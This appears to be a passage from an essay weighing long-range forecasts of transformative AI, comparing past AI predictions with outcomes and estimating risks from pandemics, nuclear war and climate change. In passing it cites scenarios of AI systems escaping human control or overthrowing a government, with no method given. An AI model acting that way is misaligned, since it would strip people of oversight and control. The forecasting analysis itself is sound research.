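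The coin flip is therefore a conditional forecast about control, not a 50% chance of superintelligence by a particular date. Christiano came closer to giving a date in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. As quoted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he saw "a reasonable chance" that within a year developers would build AI much better than humans at almost everything. Patel paraphrased Christiano's view as a one in three chance, on the current trajectory, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government.

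One of Christiano's reasons was recent progress in mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced more advances in October 2026 than mathematicians had made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He conceded that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. These differences matter because a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, while a researcher may have to train a large model to test a training idea.

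His opinion deserves attention because he knows the field well and follows the evidence closely. But readers cannot tell what assumptions lie behind "high risk", so his opinion is weaker evidence about dates than his strong language might suggest.

### What happens in real research work

Naam thinks these forecasts rely on the wrong measurements. OpenAI published data in September and November 2026 on how often its AI agents succeed at internal tasks of different lengths, and Google released a similar chart for a single period. From these, Naam calculates that AI has an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

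Forecasters who estimate METR's 80% horizon from capability scores get figures 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, while an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which could be due to the vague instructions and complicated surroundings of ordinary work.

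The gap makes the projected dates several years later than those from METR's tasks. At 80% success, going from tasks of 16 minutes to tasks of a working month takes 9.3 doublings. Starting from October 2026, this would take until early 2029 with a doubling time of 89 days, late 2029 with one of four months, and late 2031 with one of 196 days. All three dates are more than four decades before 2076.

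Naam's claim about growth is therefore more important than his claim about current ability. He finds that between June and October, the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If real-world horizons doubled only once a year, they would reach one working month in about 2036. That date would fall after 2076 only if horizons took more than five years to double.

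Four months of data from one company is a short record, and it may be hard to interpret. Researchers could respond to better AI by giving it harder tasks of the same length, and the measured horizon would then grow more slowly than the AI's real ability. However, data from actual work have an advantage over a benchmark because the forecasts are about AI doing that work.

Naam's findings are also compatible with METR's. An AI system that reliably finishes only 16-minute tasks could still greatly speed up a laboratory if people give it thousands of them, check the results and decide what to do next. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about how they use AI. But Lifland and colleagues predict that AI will soon work without those people, and OpenAI's data are evidence that it is not yet close to that.

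### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Each improvement must make the next one come sooner, even though the easiest improvements come first, so AI that speeds up research only once is not enough. METR's *Notes* describe a July 2026 commentary by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a new paper that models whether this would happen.

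A version of the research equation from growth theory shows what is at stake. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *R* the amount of research effort:

*(1/S)(dS/dt) ∝ S<sup>−φ</sup>R<sup>λ</sup>*

If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. *R* is then proportional to *S*, and the growth rate is proportional to *S<sup>λ−φ</sup>*. Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *φ* and slows down if *λ* is smaller.

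Suppose *λ* is 0.6. If *φ* is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 7% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation gives infinite efficiency within 15 years, so some limit missing from the equation would have to slow the growth. If *φ* is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the acceleration fades.

Limited computing power for experiments could also stop the loop. Suppose twice as many AI researchers on the same chips produce only 41% more research, because they must wait for experiments to finish. If *φ* is 0.5, each doubling then takes 15% longer than the one before, whereas progress would accelerate if experiments needed no chips. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 0.32 for *λ/φ* would also make the loop fade, but it comes from overall American productivity, and AI software research may be very different.

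METR's finding that the pace of progress has doubled doesn't show whether it will keep rising. AI could double the pace of research by taking over a large share of the work, after which the pace might rise further, stay where it is or fall back. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress within 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, it was not confident in its conclusion, and Anthropic removed this analysis from the public version.

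The cause of the present acceleration is also disputed. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training computation, because companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. If those inputs explain most of the change, the feedback from AI is weaker than the AI Futures Project assumes.

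### From test scores to a changed society

A forecaster who starts from test scores and ends with a transformed society must make several inferences. Researchers have tested some of them.

| Inference | Tested? |
|---|---|
| AI that passes a test can do useful work of the same kind | Yes, with mixed results |
| AI improves at a similar rate in other fields | Partly, on other benchmarks |
| Success at well-defined tasks carries over to ordinary work | Partly, in software and AI research |
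| Helping individual researchers speeds up a whole laboratory | Once, at Anthropic |
| AI progress continues to speed itself up | No |
| AI that automates AI research can soon automate most other work | No |
| People use such AI widely enough to change society | Only for weaker systems |

Passing tests is a fairly weak sign that an AI can do useful work. In a study from METR's *Notes*, software maintainers reviewed code that recent AI agents had written for a popular benchmark. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

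METR has also run trials in which programmers do some tasks with AI and others without. In early 2025, AI made experienced programmers 19% slower, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR (2026) repeated the trial with later tools. Programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither result clearly ruled out zero effect. The true gain may be larger, since some of the programmers and tasks that would have benefited most did not enter the trial. Self-reported gains are higher. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the median answers in a survey of 349 technical workers implied that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR doubts the gain was that large.

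The inference from software to other fields has better support. METR applied its method to nine other benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, scientific reasoning, robotics and self-driving, and found doubling times generally similar to its original estimate of seven months. But these benchmarks also have clear scores. They don't include work such as managing a hospital or negotiating a contract, where people may disagree for years about whether someone did the job well.

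The last inference, about adoption, will remain mostly untested until much more capable systems exist. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander separates the date when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from the date when it does even half of that work. He gives a 50% chance that the capability will exist by 2034 and a 75% chance that it will exist by 2045. He gives a 25% chance that AI will then take less than three years to reach half the work, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. His main comparison is personal computers, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable in them. If the capability arrived in 2045 and adoption took 30 years, half again as long as for personal computers, AI would still do half of all knowledge work by 2075.

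## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have been predicting human-level AI since 1950, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Comparing those predictions with what happened is a way to judge forecasters without first deciding whose model of AI is right.

### Predictions from the 1950s to the 1970s

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would pass for a person in about 30% of test conversations. No program could do this in 2000, but chatbots now can, so his forecast was at most about 25 years too early.

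Others expected much faster progress. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach presented human-level AI as imminent. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was among the prominent sceptics. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases, including Dreyfus's criticism of AI and the Dartmouth plan.

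AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of public statements, contains six predictions from before 1980. All six predicted a wait of less than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. If early predictors had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been 1 in 64.

But people who publish predictions may not be typical of their field. In the 1970s Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists, and most seem to have expected human-level AI no earlier than 2014. In later data, AI Impacts found that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later than comparable people did in public statements. The famous failed predictions are therefore good evidence that enthusiasts were too optimistic, but weaker evidence about researchers as a whole.

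### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. They used 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, usually the middle of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance.

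Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 predictions to experts, and 21 of these (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They attributed 33 to non-experts, and 13 of these (39%) fell in the same range. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no special skill at predicting when AI would arrive. They argued that this was to be expected, because experts learn from prompt feedback and no prediction of human-level AI had ever come true. They found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

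The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that it relied on a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had reached a prediction and not who the person was. Ray Kurzweil and four other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the predictor's field:

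| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The cluster remains, but it is about half as strong among ordinary AI researchers as among those who work on AGI. The data are also thin. AI Impacts had only 65 predictions left after it removed duplicates, survey results that had each been counted as one prediction, and entries collected in a biased way, and added a few missing predictions. In that dataset, people who made predictions before 2000 expected similar waits to those who made them later. This is unsurprising, since most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

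Predicting the same wait year after year can be reasonable. If human-level AI had the same chance of arriving each year, the median wait would stay the same until it arrived. A median wait of twenty years implies a yearly chance of about 3.4%. At that rate, the chance of no human-level AI in the seventy years since Dartmouth would have been only 9%. People who said "twenty years" in the 1950s were therefore probably overconfident, but the same forecast could be reasonable today.

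The dataset also contains little evidence about accuracy, because only 15 of the 95 predicted dates had passed by 2012. It mostly shows what people predict and how much they disagree.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Many more old forecasts exist on subjects other than AI, but most are hard to score. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and commissioned a new study of them, but concluded that he had learned little from them.

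Many earlier forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without giving a standard of reliability. Another from that year predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, a description that might or might not include a chess program. Some forecasts were precise enough to check. One from 1972 put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and one from 1980 put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. Both were close, as the actual figures were about 370 parts per million and 6.1 billion.

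Even precise forecasts seldom came with probabilities, which makes them hard to judge. Being right half the time is good for a forecaster who claimed 50% confidence but bad for one who claimed 90%. Muehlhauser also found few comparisons with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, so he could not tell whether the successful forecasts had been difficult. Apparently none of the organisers or funders of the most prominent studies later checked whether the forecasts came true.

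The best test so far avoids most of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists in world politics for the probability of various changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers after the last ones came due in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged which countries would openly declare and test nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also judged which countries would have their borders changed by war, negotiation or secession.

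The table gives average Brier scores. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Subject and years ahead | Changes that happened | Always predicting no change | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
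| Borders, 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Accuracy declined over longer periods but did not disappear. In forecasts 25 years ahead, proliferation experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. Experts on borders did slightly worse than non-experts, giving 37% and 14% compared with 41% and 14%.

Another measure is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen change that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 50%. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply by the same team to commentators, proliferation experts scored 98% on 5-year forecasts and 97% on 25-year forecasts. On borders, scores fell from 86% to 75%. The team accepted a commentator's explanation that specialists can learn the well-defined conditions under which a country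 acquires nuclear weapons, whereas the causes of border changes vary too much from case to case.

These results refute the claim that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead, but they offer limited support for forecasts of transformative AI. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that the period was unusually calm. The experts' success with nuclear weapons depends on only India, Pakistan and North Korea. The experts also gave Iran a 52% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, so the scores would have changed if Iran had decided to build them. Most importantly, every question concerned a kind of event that had happened before.

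Tetlock and colleagues also extrapolated the decline in accuracy beyond 25 years. They estimated that proliferation experts forecasting a century ahead would still do better than someone who always answered 50%, but that border forecasters would lose this advantage just after fifty years. Always answering 50% is a low standard for rare events, since predicting no change did better in every row of the table.

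### Recent forecasts about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the answers to 38 of 172 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament are now known, on subjects that include biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI benchmarks. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did but were about as accurate overall, so they presumably did better on some other subjects. Accuracy in this tournament, as in Tetlock's study, seems to depend on the subject as well as the forecaster.

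In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. Todd is a member of the LEAP panel and included his own forecasts from August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
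| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
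| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: median of about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Progress was faster than every forecast in the table. The largest miss was in mathematics, where OpenAI claims to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, though the solution has not yet been formally validated. In the same survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that do every task better than people was 2042, twelve years before their date for solving such a problem. The two dates are further evidence that many respondents answered casually, though they may have believed these problems were too hard for any mathematician, human or machine. Todd did little better, giving AI a 7% chance of a comparable result by the end of 2027.

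Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old rate and the new one, in case the faster rate did not last. He also misjudged how test scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one after a few doublings.

He ranks superforecasters and the general public last, and AI experts somewhat higher. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect progress too early rather than too late, and he thinks their error was small. He suggests that whatever they predicted within six months generally took six to 18. But that is up to three times as long, and if the same were true of longer forecasts, an event they expected in three years could take nine. Their public predictions also tend to lack definitions or probabilities, which makes it easy to score them too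 generously or too harshly.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made more precise predictions than most company leaders, giving dated numbers for computing power, revenue and test scores. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by comparing each quantity's growth rate with the predicted rate. It concluded that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event predicted for two years after publication would happen just over three years after it.

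The grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within each category first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave 75%, and their median was 84%. A later update, which Todd cites, put the pace at 70% to 90%. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario. The scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic's actual rate that month was about $65 billion.

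*AI 2027* therefore modestly overestimated the pace of progress, while most other forecasts of the period underestimated it. However, these grades cover only the opening stages of *AI 2027*. Its most important claims are about AI systems taking over AI research and escaping human control, and a correct revenue figure is little evidence for those.

### Who chooses the questions and scores the answers

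Most of these scores come from people with an interest in the result. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored its own tournament. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on risks from AI, and he chose which forecasts to compare. But he admits his own large errors, and most of the numbers are easy to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models, recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

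The choice of questions may matter more than who scores them. Organisers need questions that will soon have clear answers, and benchmarks provide these. But AI improves fastest where success is easy to measure, and once a benchmark is well known, developers try to raise their scores on it. Forecasters might have proved too optimistic on a list of questions about robots, hospitals or court cases. Tetlock and colleagues propose that people who disagree take turns choosing questions they expect the other side to get wrong.

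### What fast benchmark progress implies for social change

If AI reaches each level of ability sooner than forecasters expected, its effects on society should also come sooner, though not necessarily by the same proportion, because people may take just as long to adopt it.

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects the necessary AI in 2050 and a transformed society twenty years later, in 2070. If AI progresses twice as fast as expected, the AI arrives in 2038 and the transformation in 2058. The total wait falls by less than half, from 44 years to 32, because the twenty years between the AI and the transformation stay the same. For someone who expected the AI in 2096 and the transformation in 2116, the same correction moves the transformation to 2081, which is still too late for the fifty-year claim.

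The outcomes so far fit this pattern. Todd expected FrontierMath scores near 97% in 2030, and AI came close to that more than three years early. Revenue, which is more closely tied to the wider economy, passed the superforecasters' figure only about five months early. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or total output by now. This is weak evidence for slow change, because people who expect a transformation in the 2030s mostly made the same prediction.

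In mathematics, benchmark gains were a meaningful sign of progress. Todd had thought AI might learn to solve hard problems with known answers long before it produced new results, but the two came within months of each other. However, a new proof only has to be checked by mathematicians, without the years of trials that a new drug must go through.

### From four years to fifty

Recent forecasts of AI predicted slower progress than occurred, while the public predictions made before 1980 all gave dates that were too early. The older errors are a reason for caution about moving every long-range date earlier in response to the recent ones. But doubling every predicted wait to correct for the older errors would have made the recent ones worse. The biological anchors model also underestimated algorithmic progress, but that forecast comes from the same few years as the others that were too slow.

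The recent errors are also far from independent. Test scores, time horizons and revenue all rose partly because the same few companies found better training methods and spent more money. A forecaster who failed to expect this would get all of those questions wrong. The errors in the table of Todd's results should therefore count as closer to one or two surprises than six.

Forecasting the next few years mostly means judging how fast a trend will continue, but over fifty years the trend may end. Tetlock and colleagues found that the proliferation experts came closest to treating risk as accumulating at a steady yearly rate. They warn that forecasters who do this may be especially vulnerable when the rate changes.

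Suppose two forecasters both give transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years. One expects that rate to continue, which implies a 92% chance by 2076. The other expects spending on AI to slow and the yearly chance to fall to 1% after 2036, which implies a 60% chance by 2076. Their forecasts are identical for the years through 2036, so scoring them before then could not show which is right about 2076.

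## Forecasts of pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophes

Forecasters also use yearly rates to predict pandemics, wars and other catastrophes. Karnofsky counted global catastrophes among the events that might be as important as AI, but these catastrophes vary enormously in size. COVID-19 killed perhaps 25 million people, about 0.3% of humanity, and disrupted daily life for years without threatening civilisation. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans, but Europe recovered. An existential catastrophe would be worse than either because humanity could never recover. Many forecasts of "catastrophe" include events far less severe than that.

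### How yearly risks add up

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability *p* every year, and what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of at least one in *n* years is:

*P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>*

| Yearly risk | Chance of at least one in fifty years |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.3% | 14% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 2% | 64% |

Small yearly risks therefore become substantial within a lifetime, though the risk may not stay constant. A risk that starts at 1% a year comes to 39% over fifty years if it stays constant, and 18% if it halves every decade.

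The risks in different years may also share a common cause, such as lasting hostility between two countries, so the years are not independent. Forecasters face a similar problem when they don't know the true rate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true rate is 0.1% a year and a 10% chance that it is 9.1%. The average is 1%, but the fifty-year risk is only about 14%, because most of the average comes from the higher rate, which makes disaster within fifty years nearly certain but has only a 10% chance of being the true one. Averaging forecasters' yearly risks before converting them to a fifty-year figure therefore exaggerates the total, especially when the forecasters disagree widely.

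A large cumulative risk can also make a short-lived safety measure look too valuable. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticises longtermists for focusing on cumulative risk instead of the risk in a particular period. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, removing all of it for one year lowers the fifty-year risk only from 4.9% to 4.8%.

### Pandemics

In *Intensity and Frequency of Extreme Novel Epidemics*, Marco Marani and colleagues (2021) used a worldwide record of epidemics since 1600 to estimate the risk of extreme epidemics. They measured each epidemic's intensity as its deaths divided by world population and by its duration. More intense epidemics were rarer, but their frequency fell slowly as intensity rose, so very severe ones are more likely than most people might expect. They put the chance that a person would experience a pandemic like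 COVID-19 in their lifetime at about 38%, and thought it might double in the coming decades as more diseases pass from animals to people.

A 38% chance over a 73-year lifetime is equivalent to about 28% over fifty years, if the yearly risk is constant. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 is therefore a serious possibility by 2076, even if nobody causes one. The historical record is much less useful for estimating the risk from engineered diseases, which worry longtermists most, because nobody could make them during almost all of the period it covers.

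For those, researchers have to ask people for their judgement. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. The main question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. These were the median expert's answers:

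| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's forecast should then have risen to 1.5% a year. If the risk stayed at that level for fifty years, the chance of at least one such epidemic in that time would be 53%.

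A later survey gives a reason to doubt this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists a similar question after o3 had passed the test. Their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the answer, but the median was still 0.3%. The participants were different, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the later group evidently did not think the test result multiplied the risk by five.

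Parry and colleagues also asked participants to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. The median prediction was that 27% of those with AI would complete the main tasks. Only 5% did, slightly fewer than in the group without AI. After learning this, participants lowered their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 to 0.2%. Experts had thus overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, although they had underestimated how well it would do on a test. However, the trial used AI systems from mid-2025, so it does not show what current ones can do.

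COVID-19's death toll was about 250 times the threshold in these surveys, so a much smaller epidemic could meet the definition without altering the world.

### Nuclear war

The largest survey of nuclear experts, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), set a much higher threshold. Williams, Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that by 2045 nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. They surveyed 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, along with 401 members of the public, who answered a shorter set of questions. The last two columns convert the answers to a constant yearly risk and extend it to fifty years.

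| Group | Median, by 2045 | Implied yearly risk | Over fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 0.24% | 11% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% | 2% |
| The public | 10% | 0.5% | 22% |

Estimates varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%. Forecasters with excellent records can be even further apart on a narrow question. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting nuclear escalation risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022 eight such forecasters estimated the risk of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month, and the highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

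Respondents with high forecasts pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. Those with low forecasts relied on deterrence and on the fact that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record is real evidence, but it excludes only very high risks:

| True yearly risk of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without it |
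|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 5% | 2% |

The long peace is only about twice as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1% as with a yearly risk of 1%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally plausible should still give the higher one about a one in three chance. Yet over fifty years, the lower rate implies a 5% risk and the higher rate a 39% risk. The survey question also covers fewer events than the historical record, because a country could use a nuclear weapon without killing 10 million people.

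Near misses show that nuclear war could start by mistake, but they do not show how close it came, because nobody knows how often the same incident would have ended in war. In 1983, for example, Soviet satellites reported American missile launches that had not happened, and the officer on duty correctly judged the warning to be false. Suppose there have been ten comparable incidents since 1945 and they continue at the same rate. If each has a 1% chance of causing a war, the fifty-year risk is 6%. If each has a 20% chance, the risk is 71%. The probability that all ten would end peacefully is 90% in the first case and 11% in the second, so the record favors the lower chance but does not rule out the higher one. A false alarm that someone catches is also some evidence that the safeguards work.

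Forecasters also disagree about how to interpret accidents. Williams and colleagues asked how an accidental nuclear explosion before 2030 would change people's forecasts of a catastrophe by 2045. The median respondent would not have changed their forecast, and about 15% would have lowered it, some because the shock might lead governments to reduce the danger. By contrast, forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a 2022 forecasting exercise, judged an accident or false alarm the most likely route to nuclear escalation. They put the risk of full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%. If the annual risk stayed at that level, it would amount to 16% over fifty years.

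A constant rate describes nuclear risk poorly, because crises raise the risk. The median expert thought that fighting between Russia and the United States would triple the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. Experts who considered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan gave it a 25% chance by 2030 and thought it would multiply the nuclear risk by 2.3. Those medians imply that 57% of the nuclear risk to 2045 lies in futures where China invades Taiwan. Yet when Williams and colleagues asked which conflict would be the main cause of a catastrophe, the median expert gave China and the United States 15% or less. The answers come partly from different people, and China could invade without causing the later catastrophe, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many respondents had not made their forecasts consistent.

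The median expert believed that six government policies, including a secure network for leaders to communicate in a crisis, would together halve the risk. But the median estimate of the network's chance of going ahead was only 15%.

### Climate change

Climate scientists can forecast warming more precisely than anyone can forecast war, because warming follows from physical processes and from emissions that countries measure. Most of the uncertainty about warming this century concerns what governments will do and how strongly the climate will respond. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports projections that the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) published in October 2026. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published a month later by a group of independent analysts, gives similar projections.

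| Assumption | UNEP: warming by 2100 | Climate Action Tracker: warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Countries also meet their long-term targets | 2.1°C | 1.9°C to 2.1°C |

These are central estimates, and Climate Action Tracker's range for current policies is roughly 2.2°C to 3.4°C. In UNEP's most ambitious scenario, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) attributes the worsening of UNEP's outlook since 2025 to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and upward revisions of past emissions.

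Longtermists usually rate climate change below AI and engineered pandemics as an extinction risk because they see no likely way for this much warming to kill everyone. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord argued that most of the existential risk from climate change came from extreme outcomes that now look less likely. Many of the direst predictions assumed a very high emissions path that the world is not following. Climate scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet. The likely range had been 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance of a higher figure. It is now 2.5°C to 4°C, with a 95% chance of less than 5°C.

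Pessimistic estimates of deaths from climate change assume much more warming than current policies would cause. *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming*, a forum discussion, cites a 2023 paper by Richards and colleagues that estimated six billion deaths from starvation at 8°C to 12°C or more of warming. One participant thought this estimate was too high because it assumed that people would not change how much land they farmed.

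Some evidence also supports critics of the ranking. One reader of *The Precipice Revisited* pointed out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, now expects several kinds of serious harm to begin at lower temperatures than it previously did, in some cases about a degree lower, though the reader thought the fall in expected warming mattered more. Warming could also push natural systems past points from which they do not recover. Balkan Green Energy News' *UNEP 1.5°C warming threshold to be exceeded within the next few years* (2026) lists the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and a major system of Atlantic currents.

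Another objection is that ranking causes separately hides how they interact. Warming might contribute to a nuclear war by causing food shortages or mass migration, and a table of causes would then count the deaths under nuclear war. Including these indirect deaths could make climate change considerably more important, even if it is unlikely to kill everyone by itself.

The ranking is also a poor guide to who will suffer in the next fifty years. Climate Action Tracker reports more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now could reasonably put climate change first and still accept Ord's low estimate of the chance that it ends civilisation.

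### Ord's table of existential risks

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that each of these causes would bring about an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Cause | Chance within a century |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
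| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

If the overall risk were constant, 1 in 6 over a century would be about 9% over fifty years. But Ord does not expect it to be constant, and the risk from AI should be highest around when very capable systems arrive.

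Ord's estimates for natural risks have the firmest basis, because humans have survived those risks for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1 in 500 chance of ending humanity each century, the chance of surviving that long would be less than 2%. His figure for nuclear war is low partly because he knew of no scientific account of how a war with existing weapons would kill everyone or permanently end civilisation.

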